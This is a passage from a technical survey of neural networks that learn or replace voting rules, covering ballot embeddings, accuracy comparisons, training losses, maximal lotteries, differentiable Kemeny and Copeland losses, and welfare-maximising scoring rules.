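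The initial label of a node shows only whether it is a voter or a candidate, and all nodes use the same weights. Swapping two candidates on every ballot therefore swaps their scores, and exchanging two voters' ballots leaves all scores unchanged. The number of parameters does not depend on the number of voters or candidates, so the network accepts elections of any size.

| Design | Anonymity guaranteed | Neutrality guaranteed | Voters | Candidates |
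|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-hot ballots, perceptron | no | no | up to a maximum | up to a maximum |
| Set network | yes | no | any number | up to a maximum |
| Embedding, perceptron | yes | no | any number | fixed by the table |
| Voter–candidate graph | yes | yes | any number | any number |

### When an embedding loses the winner

A summary can discard information that the target rule depends on. *DeepVoting* defines an embedding *T* as preserving a rule *f* if some function *f*′ satisfies *f*′(*T*(*P*)) = *f*(*P*) for every profile *P*. In other words, the embedding alone is enough to determine the rule's result. This fails if two profiles have the same embedding but different results under *f*.

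The tournament embedding does not preserve enough information to compute the Borda winner. In the nine-voter election, *a* beats *b* and *c*, and *b* beats *c*. The tournament would be the same if all nine voters submitted *abc*, but Borda would then elect *a*, with 18 points, instead of *b*. A network that receives only the tournament must give the same answer for both elections, so it gets at least one wrong, however long it trains.

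The weighted tournament determines the Borda winner, because a candidate's Borda score is the sum of that candidate's row, but it does not determine the Plurality winner. Suppose nine voters submit 3 *abc*, 2 *bac*, 2 *bca* and 2 *cab*. Then *a* still beats both rivals by 5 to 4, and *b* still beats *c* by 7 to 2. But *b* now has four first places to *a*'s three, so Plurality elects *b* instead of *a*.

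Rank frequencies, which count how often each candidate appears in each position, preserve every scoring rule, including Plurality and Borda, but they don't always determine the Condorcet winner. For example, suppose one group of five voters casts the ballots *abc*, *abc*, *bac*, *bca* and *cab*, and another casts *abc*, *acb*, *bac*, *bac* and *cba*. The rank frequencies are the same in both groups, with *a* and *b* each having two first places, two second places and one third place. But *a* beats both rivals by 3 to 2 in the first group, and *b* beats both rivals by 3 to 2 in the second. No rule based on rank frequencies alone can therefore satisfy the Condorcet axiom, so an embedding that keeps only these frequencies cannot preserve Copeland, Maximin or Kemeny, which all satisfy it.

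The weighted tournament preserves Copeland, Maximin and Kemeny, since each depends only on head-to-head counts. The plain tournament preserves Copeland but not the other two. When the majorities form a cycle, Maximin and Kemeny depend on which majority is narrowest, which the plain tournament doesn't record. None of the embeddings preserves instant runoff, which repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first places.

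### What universality theorems leave out

A kind of network is universal for a class of functions if it can approximate any function in that class as closely as desired, given a suitable size and weights. Multilayer perceptrons are universal for a very wide class of functions of their input, but if the input is an embedding, they cannot recover information the embedding has lost. For anonymous rules without ties, DeepSets and Set Transformers were already known to be universal, and Anil and Bao proved the same for graph isomorphism networks.

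The theorem holds for DeepSets because the encoder can give each possible ranking its own one-hot code, so the codes add up to the tally. In the order *abc*, *acb*, *bac*, *bca*, *cab*, *cba*, the nine-voter tally is 4, 1, 0, 3, 0, 1. The decoder must then assign a winner to each of the 2,002 possible tallies, which a large enough perceptron can do. With ten candidates, however, this code would be 3.6 million digits long. The theorem shows that suitable weights exist. It doesn't establish whether a network of practical size has them, whether training will find them, or how many examples training would need.

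Li and colleagues state a universality theorem for their voter–candidate graph, but it is false. Consider these eight ballots:

```
abcd   dabc   cdab   bcda   abdc   cabd   dcab   bdca
```

Each candidate appears in each position exactly twice. All four candidate nodes therefore start with the same label and the same set of edge values, and all eight voter nodes are alike too. Each layer updates the candidates in the same way, so they finish with equal scores. However, candidate *b* beats both *c* and *d* by 5 to 3, no other candidate beats more than one rival, and Copeland elects *b* alone. No choice of weights can make the network match Copeland here. Giving each candidate a distinguishing label would remove the obstacle, but the network would no longer be guaranteed to be neutral. Such perfectly balanced profiles are rare in large random elections, so this flaw probably has little effect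 on the accuracy figures below.

### How many examples a learner needs

A separate theory covers how many examples a learner needs. *The learnability of voting rules* (Procaccia, Zohar and colleagues, 2009) studies a learner who knows which family of rules the target belongs to and receives profiles labelled with the target's winner. As in the 2008 paper on scoring rules, the learned rule needs only near-complete agreement with the target.

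Learning a scoring rule takes few examples. Each labelled profile restricts the points that the rule can give each place. If the nine voters' winner is *b*, for instance, a second place must be worth more than 0.4 of a first place. These restrictions are linear inequalities, so a linear program can find points that satisfy them. Procaccia and colleagues measure the richness of a family of rules by its "generalised dimension", which largely determines how many examples a learner needs. For scoring rules with *m* candidates, this dimension is between *m* − 3 and *m*.

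The second family consists of voting trees, which are knockout schedules of pairwise comparisons. The majority decides each match, and a candidate may enter at several places. The family of all such trees is far richer than the first family. With 2*k* + 2 candidates, its dimension is at least 2ᵏ, so the number of examples needed grows exponentially. If the number of entries in the schedule is at most polynomial in *m*, a polynomial number of examples is enough, though finding a tree that fits them can still be NP-hard.

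Later papers often misstate this result. When discussing how well networks copy rules based on pairwise comparisons, both *DeepVoting* and Anil and Bao cite it as showing that learning such rules takes exponentially many samples. But the theorem concerns a learner who must be ready for any voting tree. It does not show that Copeland or Maximin is hard to learn, and a learner who knows that the target is Copeland needs no examples. The proven minimum is also small at the sizes in these experiments. With 11 candidates and an allowed error of 5 per cent, it is about 20 examples, while *DeepVoting* trained on 100,000. Li and colleagues cite the same paper as proof that neural networks can learn traditional voting rules, although its results are not about neural networks.

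The guarantee for scoring rules assumes that the target is a scoring rule. Procaccia and colleagues also proved that in large elections, for almost every possible voting rule, no scoring rule or small voting tree agrees with it on much more than half of all profiles. A designer who doesn't know the target's family therefore has a reason to use a more flexible model, such as a neural network, but the guarantee for scoring rules does not cover such a model.

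### Early copies and the pull towards Borda

Hornischer and Terzopoulou report that Kujawska, Slavkovik and Rückmann (2020) trained several standard machine-learning methods on elections with 20 candidates and 25 voters, hoping to find a fast substitute for rules that are NP-hard to compute. The best models copied Borda almost perfectly but reached only 85 per cent accuracy for Kemeny. They did slightly better on Dodgson's rule, which elects the candidate who needs the fewest swaps on the ballots to become the Condorcet winner.

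Burka and colleagues tested which rule a network resembles after limited training. They used 7 to 11 voters, 3 to 5 candidates and at most 3,000 profiles, drawn under impartial culture, which makes every ranking equally likely for every voter. With limited samples, the network's choices were closest to Borda's, whichever rule it had trained on. With three candidates and seven voters, a network trained on Plurality agreed with Borda on 95 per cent of profiles and with Plurality on 86 per cent. Networks trained to elect Condorcet winners were also closest to Borda with up to 1,000 profiles, and moved closer to Copeland with more. Adding layers made little difference.

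Burka and colleagues suggest that this reflects the complexity, or salience, of the different rules. Their choice of code probably explains much of it. With one digit per pair of candidates, a Borda score is a sum of digits, or of digits subtracted from 1, which a single layer can compute. Plurality is not a sum in this code, because the network has to detect whether a candidate beats all the others on each ballot. In a one-hot code, both rules are sums, and Anil and Bao's networks learned Plurality perfectly. Burka and colleagues knew that a code can favour a rule, and they left out one based on the order of candidates because it helped Borda. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* likewise treats the pull towards Borda as a sign that common encodings bias what networks learn.

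### Accuracy with larger networks

The table gives the share of test elections in which each network elected the target rule's winner. The first four rows come from Anil and Bao, the fifth from *DeepVoting* and the last from Li and colleagues.

| Network | Candidates | Voters | Plurality | Borda | Copeland | Maximin | Kemeny |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron, one-hot ballots | 2–29 | 2–99 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
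| DeepSets | 2–29 | 2–99 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| Graph isomorphism network | 2–29 | 2–99 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| Set Transformer | 2–29 | 2–99 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| Perceptron, best embedding for each rule | 11 | 44 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.91 | – |
| Voter–candidate graph | 20 | 100 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.70 | – |

Networks that receive whole ballots copy scoring rules almost perfectly, but they elect the wrong Copeland or Maximin winner in roughly one election in five, even though the set networks are universal and were trained on about 20 million elections. One likely reason is that Copeland and Maximin depend on many close counts. With 29 candidates there are 406 head-to-head comparisons, and a network that gets a 50–49 result wrong may pick the wrong winner. A small error in a Borda score changes the winner only if the top two candidates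 are nearly tied.

Unlike the perceptron, the set networks can process elections with more voters than they were trained on, which is their main advantage. The Set Transformer, trained on at most 99 voters, kept its accuracy of 0.99 on Borda with 150 to 199 voters, and its accuracy on Kemeny fell only from 0.94 to 0.92. The voter–candidate graph also allows more candidates than in training. Li and colleagues trained a network on such graphs with at most ten candidates, and it still copied Borda perfectly with twenty.

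### Accuracy with embeddings

*DeepVoting* trained a separate network for each rule on each of the three embeddings, and on all three together. Bold figures mark inputs that keep all the information needed to apply the rule, so a network could copy it perfectly.

| Input | Plurality | Borda | Copeland | Maximin | Instant runoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank frequency | **0.999** | **0.086** | 0.552 | 0.720 | 0.118 |
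| Tournament | 0.355 | 0.826 | **1.000** | 0.902 | 0.446 |
| Weighted tournament | 0.289 | **0.934** | **0.087** | **0.790** | 0.118 |
| All three | **0.997** | **0.844** | **1.000** | **0.913** | 0.106 |

With a well-chosen embedding, a small network performs as well as a much larger one or better, but much of that performance comes from the embedding. To copy Copeland from the tournament, for example, the network only has to add up each row and pick the largest total, because the difficult step of counting the votes in every comparison is already done. A designer must know in advance what the rule depends on to choose such an embedding.

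A network can also copy a rule poorly when the embedding keeps all the information the rule needs. Two of the lowest scores in the table are for such cases, Borda from rank frequencies and Copeland from the weighted tournament. Maximin depends on the sizes of the majorities, yet the network copied it better from the plain tournament, which omits them, than from the weighted one.

Those two networks probably ignored the ballots. This is an inference from the figures in *DeepVoting*, which does not report it as a finding. Their accuracies, 0.086 and 0.087, are close to the 1/11 expected from guessing among 11 candidates. Their losses are 0.165 and 0.163. The loss compares the network's lottery with the target's, and the published values fit an average of the absolute differences over the 11 candidates. By that measure, a network that always gives each candidate a probability of 1/11 is off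 by 10/11 for the true winner and by 1/11 for each of the ten others. These differences total 20/11, and dividing by 11 gives a loss of 0.165.

A network that elects the same candidate every time would also match these figures. It would be right in one election out of eleven, and in the other ten the differences would add up to 2, giving an average loss of 0.165. *DeepVoting*'s tests on single-peaked profiles, where the candidates lie on a line and voters prefer those nearer to their favourite, help distinguish the two explanations. A uniform lottery would still have a loss of 0.165 there, but the Copeland network has a loss of 0.182, which is 2/11, and an accuracy of zero. This is what we would expect if the network always elects one candidate who never wins a single-peaked election, so a fixed winner is the better explanation, at least for this network.

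Three of the four instant-runoff networks show the same pattern, with accuracies of 0.106 to 0.118 and losses near 0.16. *DeepVoting* concludes that instant runoff is the hardest rule to learn, and relates this to information lost in the embeddings. But if three of the networks stopped responding to the ballots, their scores are little evidence about the embeddings. Only the tournament network, with an accuracy of 0.446, gives an idea of how much a network can learn about instant runoff from an embedding.

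### Why the figures are hard to compare

*DeepVoting* compares its accuracies with Anil and Bao's, for example 1.00 against 0.83 for Copeland, but the elections differed in size. *DeepVoting* always used 11 candidates and 44 voters, while a single network of Anil and Bao's had to handle anything from 2 to 29 candidates. Their Kemeny figures cover only 3 to 10 candidates, because computing the correct winners for larger elections took too long. The set networks' higher scores on Kemeny than on Copeland therefore don't show that Kemeny is easier to copy. Random guessing would succeed in roughly 18 per cent of the Kemeny elections if all sizes are equally common, compared with 5 per cent of Li and colleagues' 20-candidate elections.

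The treatment of ties also affects measured accuracy. Anil and Bao removed tied elections for every rule except Kemeny, for which their software could not easily detect ties. For example, if one *abc* voter in the nine-voter election submitted *acb*, the resulting Borda tie would exclude the election from the Borda test. Removing ties makes a test easier because it excludes the closest elections. Keeping them can understate a network's accuracy, because the network may elect one tied winner when the label names another. This may have lowered the Kemeny scores. *DeepVoting* trains on ties, with a lottery over the tied candidates as the target, but measures accuracy only on profiles with a unique winner.

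Differences in training can outweigh differences in design. DeepSets copied Borda with an accuracy of 0.96 in Anil and Bao's experiments but only 0.46 in Li and colleagues', even though Li and colleagues tested it with just ten candidates. Anil and Bao's version had ten times as many parameters and trained on about 20 million elections, compared with 100,000. Li and colleagues' own network reached 1.00 on Borda with the same small training set. They attribute this to neutrality, since their network does not have to learn to treat all candidates the same way. That is plausible, but their network also starts from Borda scores, and each candidate's node can add up the scores on its edges. A version of DeepSets that received the same scores reached only 0.41, so the scores alone do not explain the gap. But the two networks differ in their whole structure, so the comparison cannot show how much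 of the gain comes from neutrality.

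## Lotteries and losses: making the choice of a winner trainable

All the networks described so far learn by the same procedure. The designer runs the network on a batch of profiles and computes a loss, a number that is high when the outputs are bad. A computer then calculates the gradient, which is the rate at which the loss changes with each parameter. It moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and the process repeats many thousands of times. The procedure works only if small changes in the parameters change the loss.

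### Why naming a winner gives no gradient

A rule that names a single winner does not meet this condition. An example is the scoring rule that awards 1, *s* and 0 points, with *s* as its only parameter, applied to the nine-voter profile (4 *abc*, 1 *acb*, 3 *bca*, 1 *cba*). With the utilities in case 2 of the earlier table, the utilitarian welfare of *a*, *b* and *c* is 2.30, 4.30 and 2.40, so *b* is the best winner.

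As the earlier comparison of Plurality and Borda showed, the rule elects *a* when *s* is below 0.4 and *b* when it is above. The winner's welfare is therefore 2.30 below 0.4 and 4.30 above it. Its slope is zero on both sides and undefined at the jump, so training that starts at *s* = 0.3 stays there, although a much better rule lies just above 0.4. A neural network that names one winner has the same problem with every parameter. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* describes many voting rules as piecewise constant.

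The usual remedy is to output a lottery. The network's last layer produces one score per candidate, called a logit and written *z*(*c*), and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

```
p(c) = exp(z(c)) / ( sum over all candidates d of exp(z(d)) )
```

The probabilities are positive and add up to 1, so the network is a PSCF. Suppose the scoring rule's points serve as logits: 5 for *a*, 3 + 5*s* for *b* and 1 + 4*s* for *c*. Raising *s* from 0.30 to 0.31 then changes the lottery over *a*, *b* and *c* from (0.600, 0.364, 0.036) to (0.588, 0.375, 0.037), and expected welfare rises from 3.03 to 3.05. This small rise is enough to determine which way to move *s*.

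The lottery must still be turned into a single winner. *DeepVoting* notes that the winner can be drawn at random from the lottery, while Li and colleagues suggest electing the candidate with the highest probability. The second option gives an ordinary voting rule, but not quite the one that training evaluated. For example, a lottery that gives two candidates probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49 has roughly the average of their welfare, whereas the rule always elects the first candidate.

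### Three losses and their gradients

Cross-entropy, also called negative log-likelihood, compares the lottery with one target winner *t*. The target may come from a known rule or, when the aim is welfare, from an oracle, a procedure that uses the voters' utilities to pick the best candidate. The loss is −log *p*(*t*), which is 0 when the target has probability 1, about 1.1 when it has probability one third, and about 4.6 when it has probability 0.01.

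The L1 distance between the lottery *p* and a target lottery *q*, which may be a tie, is the sum of |*p*(*c*) − *q*(*c*)| over the candidates. Both of these are rule losses. Li and colleagues write that all earlier work on learned voting used negative log-likelihood, but *DeepVoting* trained its networks on the L1 distance.

The welfare loss, which Li and colleagues introduced for this purpose, needs no target. It is minus the expected welfare of the lottery:

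```
L = − ( sum over c of p(c) · sw(c) )
```

Here *sw*(*c*) is the social welfare of candidate *c*, which the designer knows during training because the utilities are simulated or come from a data set of ratings.

To see what each loss does to the logits, start with the softmax. Raising *z*(*k*) changes *p*(*k*) at the rate *p*(*k*)(1 − *p*(*k*)), and changes the probability of any other candidate *c* at the rate −*p*(*c*)*p*(*k*). Substituting these rates into the losses gives the slope of each loss with respect to *z*(*k*):

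```
cross-entropy:    p(k) − t(k)
L1 distance:      2 · p(t) · ( p(k) − t(k) )
welfare loss:     − p(k) · ( sw(k) − W )
```

In these formulas, *t*(*k*) is 1 if *k* is the target and 0 otherwise, and *W* is the expected welfare of the current lottery. The L1 formula applies to a target with a single winner, for which the distance simplifies to 2(1 − *p*(*t*)).

The nine-voter election again serves as an example. Suppose each voter's utilities are equally likely to be any three numbers that add up to 1. A first choice is then worth 11/18 on average, a second choice 5/18 and a third choice 2/18, so the expected welfare of *a*, *b* and *c* is 3.50, 3.33 and 2.17. An untrained network that gives each candidate a probability of one third has an expected welfare of 3.00. With *a* as the target, the slopes are:

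| Loss | *a* | *b* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | −0.67 | +0.33 | +0.33 |
| L1 distance | −0.44 | +0.22 | +0.22 |
| Welfare loss | −0.17 | −0.11 | +0.28 |

Training moves each logit against its slope. The welfare loss raises the logits of *a* and *b*, because both are better than the current average, and lowers only that of *c*. Cross-entropy lowers the logits of *b* and *c* equally, although electing *b* would reduce welfare by 0.17 and electing *c* would reduce it by 1.33. Anil and Bao, who trained on an oracle's choices, acknowledge this weakness of "penalizing all wrong predictions equally".

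The weakness is less severe over a whole training run than on one example. The same ballots can come from many different utilities, and the oracle sometimes names *b*. Averaged over these cases, the slope of cross-entropy for candidate *k* is *p*(*k*) minus the share of cases in which *k* is best. If *b* is best more often than *c*, *b* ends up with a higher probability. Cross-entropy therefore reflects how often each candidate is best, but not how much is lost when another wins.

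### Confident mistakes

The welfare loss has a weakness too. Its slope contains the factor *p*(*k*), so it is close to zero for any candidate whose probability is close to zero, even the best one. Suppose the network gives *c* a probability of 0.98 and the others 0.01 each. The slope for *a*, the best candidate, is then only −0.013, compared with −0.99 under cross-entropy. This is probably part of why Anil and Bao consider it easier to train on an oracle's choices than to have the network pick a winner and receive the welfare as a reward. The reward method has the same average gradient as the welfare loss, plus noise from the random draw of the winner.

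The gradient also depends on the scale of the welfare numbers. Adding a constant to every candidate's welfare changes nothing, since the formula subtracts the average, but multiplying by ten makes the gradient ten times as large. This is a practical difficulty for Nash welfare, which multiplies the voters' utilities together. If fifty voters each value a candidate at 0.3, the product is about 7 × 10⁻²⁷, and the gradient is negligible. Taking logarithms fixes this, but it can change which candidate is best when the ballots leave the utilities uncertain, because the average of a logarithm generally differs from the logarithm of the average.

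The L1 distance also gives weak corrections, since its gradient is that of cross-entropy multiplied by 2*p*(*t*). This may explain why some networks in *DeepVoting* seem to have elected the same candidate whatever the ballots. Under impartial culture, each of the 11 candidates is equally likely to be the target. If each target is a single winner, a network that ignores the ballots has an average L1 distance of 20/11 whichever lottery it outputs, so it can drift towards a fixed winner without increasing its average loss. Once it gets there, the gradient almost vanishes, because either the target has a probability near 0, which makes 2*p*(*t*) tiny, or the target is the fixed winner and there is nothing to correct. Cross-entropy would penalise a fixed winner heavily and push the network back towards equal probabilities. Retraining the same networks with cross-entropy would test this explanation.

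### When the losses favour different winners

Suppose that, given the ballots, candidate *a* is best with probability 0.6 and beats *b* by 1 unit of welfare in those cases. With probability 0.4, *b* is best and beats *a* by 3 units. No other candidate comes close. The losses then lead to different lotteries, even with unlimited data and perfect training:

| Loss | Best lottery | Most probable winner |
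|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy to the oracle's choice | *a* 0.6, *b* 0.4 | *a* |
| L1 distance to the oracle's choice | *a* 1 | *a* |
| Welfare loss | *b* 1 | *b* |

Electing *a* matches the oracle's choice in 60 per cent of cases but loses 3 units of welfare in the rest, an average loss of 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 units. Electing *b* matches it in 40 per cent of cases and loses 1 unit in the rest, an average loss of 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. A designer who judges the network by its accuracy would therefore choose *a* and lose 0.6 units more on average than with *b*. Changing the loss function would recover this welfare, but training for longer would not.

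The conflict arises only because rankings leave the utilities uncertain. When Li and colleagues gave their network the utilities themselves, the two kinds of loss performed almost identically. With rankings, the network trained with cross-entropy was often more accurate at picking the best candidate, while the one trained with the welfare loss achieved higher welfare.

### Why the best lottery is usually a single winner

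The table shows the welfare loss putting all the probability on one candidate, and this is true in general. Fix a profile, and let *w*(*c*) be the expected welfare of candidate *c* given the ballots. The network sees only the ballots, so its lottery *p* is the same whichever utilities lie behind them, and the expected welfare of the lottery is

```
sum over c of p(c) · w(c)   ≤   max over c of w(c)
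```

The left side is a weighted average of the numbers *w*(*c*), so it cannot exceed the largest of them. The two sides are equal only if every candidate with positive probability has the largest *w*(*c*). Therefore, unless several candidates tie for the highest expected welfare, the best lottery elects one candidate with certainty.

In this setting the lottery is a training device. It provides a gradient, and as training succeeds, the probabilities move towards 0 and 1. They never reach those values, because the softmax of finite logits is always positive, so electing the most probable candidate is a sensible last step. Built-in symmetry does not change the lottery's role. An anonymous and neutral network must give both candidates equal probability when the two ballots are *ab* and *ba*, but if the assumed utilities treat candidates alike, both candidates have the same expected welfare,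 so choosing between them at random does not lower expected welfare.

The proof relies on treating each profile separately and on averaging welfare. Truthfulness constraints link different profiles, which is why lotteries helped in Sandholm's divorce example. Losses built from regret or from axioms such as participation can also link profiles. Distortion measures the worst case instead of an average, so a lottery can do better than any single candidate there too.

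Under Rawlsian welfare, the order in which a designer takes the expectation and the minimum can change how a lottery ranks against a certain winner. Suppose two voters have different favourites, and each values their own favourite at 1 and the other candidate at 0. Whoever wins, the worse-off voter gets 0, so Li and colleagues' formula gives a coin toss a welfare of 0. A designer who instead took the minimum of the voters' expected utilities would give the coin toss 0.5 and prefer it to either candidate.

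### Rules that are meant to randomise

Some rules use lotteries for reasons other than training. Random dictatorship draws one ballot and elects the candidate at the top of it, which gives *a*, *b* and *c* probabilities of 5/9, 3/9 and 1/9 in the nine-voter election. Using the figures above, its expected welfare is 3.30, compared with 3.50 for electing *a*. But the rule is strategyproof, because a ballot matters only if it is drawn, and the candidate ranked first on it then wins. Training on the welfare loss alone would move a network away from this rule.

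Maximal lotteries extend the idea of a Condorcet winner to elections that have none. Germain Kreweras first considered them in 1965 and Peter Fishburn studied them in more detail in 1984, according to *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015). The definition starts from the majority margins. *M*(*x*, *y*) is the number of voters who prefer *x* to *y* minus the number who prefer *y* to *x*. A lottery *p* is maximal if

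```
sum over x of p(x) · M(x, y)  ≥  0     for every candidate y
```

If we draw a candidate from the lottery *p* and compare it with any fixed rival, the expected margin is never negative. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) describes this as a game in which an adversary chooses a rival lottery and still cannot expect to win. The game is symmetric and zero-sum, so von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that such a lottery exists. Linear programming finds one in polynomial time.

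A Condorcet winner gets probability 1, as *a* does in the nine-voter election. If the nine voters instead submit 4 *abc*, 3 *bca* and 2 *cab*, then *a* beats *b* by 3 votes, *b* beats *c* by 5 and *c* beats *a* by 1. The maximal lottery gives *a* 5/9, *b* 1/9 and *c* 3/9. Its expected margin against *a*, for instance, is (1/9)(−3) + (3/9)(1) = 0. The maximal lottery is always unique when the number of voters is odd.

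Randomness is essential here. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* (Brandl and Brandt, 2026) considers two requirements. *Population-consistency* requires that if two separate electorates choose the same lottery, their union must choose it too. *Composition-consistency* concerns clones, which are candidates who appear next to each other on every ballot. Together, the clones must get the probability that one of them would get if the others weren't running, and they must divide it as if only they were running. If *c* in the last example had a clone whom five of the nine voters ranked just below *c*, *c* would keep 3/9 and the clone would get nothing.

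Brandl and Brandt proved that maximal lotteries are the only PSCF that satisfies both population-consistency and composition-consistency. The theorem assumes an infinite supply of possible candidates and a few technical conditions, such as that duplicating the whole electorate changes nothing. Random dictatorship satisfies population-consistency but not composition-consistency. No rule that returns only a set of tied winners can satisfy both, even if composition-consistency is weakened to ignore how clones divide their share.

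A network could learn maximal lotteries from a rule loss with the correct lottery as the target, but there is little reason to train one when a linear program gives the exact answer. Electing the lottery's most probable candidate would also discard the properties that make maximal lotteries attractive.

### Voting rules hidden in loss functions

The losses above depend on a target rule, an oracle or known utilities. *Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) instead builds the voting rule into the loss. The data are comparisons, each recording that somebody prefers one candidate to another. Every candidate *c* has an adjustable score *r*(*c*). Training fits the scores to the comparisons, and sorting the candidates by score gives a ranking. The simplest version has no network that reads ballots, and fitting the scores directly determines the election result.

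For a comparison in which somebody prefers *c* to *d*, let Δ = *r*(*c*) − *r*(*d*), and let σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + exp(−*x*)), a curve that rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The three losses are:

```
Bradley–Terry:    log( 1 + exp(−Δ/τ) )
Soft Kemeny:      σ( −Δ/τ )
Soft Copeland:    − tanh( β · ( σ(Δ/τ) − 1/2 ) )  +  (λ/2) · Δ²
```

The temperature τ sets how gradually each loss changes as the two candidates swap places. In Soft Copeland, β controls how quickly the first term levels off, and λ sets the strength of a penalty on large score differences.

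The Bradley–Terry loss is the standard one. The main application An and colleagues have in mind is training language models. Developers ask people which of two answers is better, fit a reward model to the comparisons with this loss, and train the language model to produce answers with high rewards. People disagree, so the loss has to combine conflicting preferences. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proved that this loss orders the alternatives by Borda count.

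The proof is short if every pair comes up equally often. At the minimum the slope with respect to each score is zero, which means that

```
sum over d ≠ c of σ( (r(c) − r(d))/τ )  =  sum over d ≠ c of (share of voters who prefer c to d)
```

The right side is the Borda score of *c* divided by the number of voters. Adding σ(0) = 1/2 to both sides makes the left side a sum over all candidates, including *c*. This sum is the same increasing function of *r*(*c*) for every candidate, so a higher Borda score always means a higher *r*(*c*). For the nine voters, with τ = 1 and the score of *c* set to 0, the fitted scores are 0.62 for *a* and 0.77 for *b*. Borda's winner *b* comes first, although five of the nine voters prefer *a* to *b*. If the data contained only comparisons between *a* and *b*, the same loss would put *a* first.

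### Soft Kemeny

The Soft Kemeny loss is close to 1 when the scores contradict a comparison and close to 0 when they agree with it. Its total is therefore a smooth count of disagreements, which is what the Kemeny rule minimises. Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2024), in *Soft Condorcet Optimization for Ranking of General Agents*, had already used the same loss to rank AI systems and game players. They proved that a Condorcet winner gets the highest allowed score. Combining the two directions of each comparison shows why. For the nine voters, the total loss is a constant plus

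```
σ( (r(b) − r(a))/τ )  +  σ( (r(c) − r(a))/τ )  +  5 · σ( (r(c) − r(b))/τ )
```

The multipliers are the majority margins 1, 1 and 5. Raising *r*(*a*) lowers both terms that contain it, so *r*(*a*) rises until it reaches the upper limit.

The limit is necessary because without one the loss keeps falling as the scores spread apart and has no minimum. It must also be wide enough to avoid a tie between *a* and *b*. If the scores can differ by no more than about 2.9τ, the loss for these nine voters is lowest when both are at the upper limit. Lanctot and colleagues allowed scores from 0 to 100 with τ of 1 or ½, a range far wider than 2.9τ.

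An and colleagues prove that, as τ goes to 0, the minimisers approach a Kemeny ranking if the model can represent one, and otherwise the best ranking it can represent. The theorem assumes that training finds the lowest point of the loss, which is hard to ensure because the loss is not convex and gradient descent can get stuck. They stress that the gradient vanishes for pairs that the scores order correctly by a wide margin, but by the same formula it also vanishes for pairs ordered wrongly by a wide margin. At Δ = −5τ, the slope is about 150 times smaller than under the Bradley–Terry loss. Lowering τ brings the loss closer to Kemeny but makes more of the wrongly ordered pairs hard to correct.

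In practice gradient descent does fairly well. Lanctot and colleagues ran it on 12,680 profiles from PrefLib, an archive of real preference data. When a profile had a Condorcet winner and at most 500 candidates, the learned ranking put that winner first in 92 to 100 per cent of cases, depending on the number of candidates. With more than 500 candidates, the figure fell to 56 per cent. With at most ten candidates, they could compute the exact Kemeny ranking, and the learned ranking reversed at most 4.3 per cent of its pairs on average.

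### Soft Copeland

The link between Soft Copeland and the Copeland rule is much weaker. An and colleagues prove two theorems. The first shows that for a single pair of candidates, the fitted scores agree with the majority, which is also true of the Bradley–Terry loss. The second takes the scores as given and shows that a smoothed count of wins approaches an exact count, but a win here means outscoring a rival in the model, not beating that rival among the voters. Neither theorem shows that minimising the loss over three or more candidates elects the Copeland winner.

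The loss need not put the Copeland winner first. When the penalty λ is large, the scores stay close together and the tanh term is almost linear. Setting the derivatives to zero then makes each candidate's score proportional to the sum of its majority margins, which gives the Borda order. For the nine voters with τ = β = 1, the loss puts *b* first unless λ is below about 0.026, although *a* is the Copeland winner.

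When λ is very small, the scores spread out and the tanh term levels off. Each pair then contributes its majority margin, with a sign that depends on whether the scores agree with the majority, which is Kemeny's objective. Larger majorities therefore count for more, whereas Copeland ignores their size. With the ballots 4 *abc*, 3 *bca* and 2 *cab*, Copeland gives a three-way tie, while the loss favours Kemeny's ranking *abc*.

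The experiments in *Differential Voting* do not remove this doubt. They use simulated comparisons between 5, 7 or 9 alternatives, with one free score for each alternative. When the simulated voters had different preferences, the Bradley–Terry loss often missed the Condorcet winner, and Soft Copeland usually found it. But the Copeland and Kemeny rules both choose the Condorcet winner whenever there is one, so this result cannot show which of the two rules Soft Copeland follows. An and colleagues did not train a language model, and they list real annotation data and the later stages of language-model training as open questions.

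Soft Kemeny has a more immediate use in training networks that read ballots. Training a network to copy Kemeny requires the correct winners as labels, and computing them was slow enough to limit Anil and Bao to ten candidates. The Soft Kemeny loss needs only the head-to-head counts, which are quick to compute. A designer could apply this loss to the scores a network outputs for each profile, and so train the network towards Kemeny without computing a Kemeny winner.

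## Learning rules that maximise social welfare

A network trained to copy the Kemeny rule can at best reproduce it. A designer who wants to make voters better off can instead train a network to maximise welfare. The most common measure of welfare is the sum of voters' utilities. Theorists already know the best rule for this objective under certain assumptions, and that rule provides a benchmark for trained networks.

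### The best rule for the sum of utilities

Boutilier and colleagues assume that voters' utilities are drawn independently from the same distribution, which treats all candidates alike. They prove that expected welfare is then highest under a scoring rule that gives each place on the ballot points equal to the expected utility of the candidate ranked there.

Their proof uses an older characterisation of scoring rules, but a more direct argument also works. Given the ballots, a candidate's expected welfare is the sum of the voters' expected utilities for that candidate. Voters' utilities are drawn independently, so each term in the sum depends only on that voter's own ballot. The distribution is symmetric across candidates, so the term depends only on the candidate's place on that ballot. The expected utility for each place therefore serves as its points in a scoring rule, and a candidate's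 total points equal their expected welfare.

Suppose again that there are three candidates and every set of utilities that sums to 1 is equally likely. If we list a voter's utilities from first choice to last, the possible lists form a triangle with corners (1, 0, 0), (1/2, 1/2, 0) and (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). The average point of a triangle is the average of its corners, which gives the points for each place:

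```
first place:    (1 + 1/2 + 1/3) / 3  =  11/18
second place:   (0 + 1/2 + 1/3) / 3  =   5/18
third place:    (0 +  0  + 1/3) / 3  =   2/18
```

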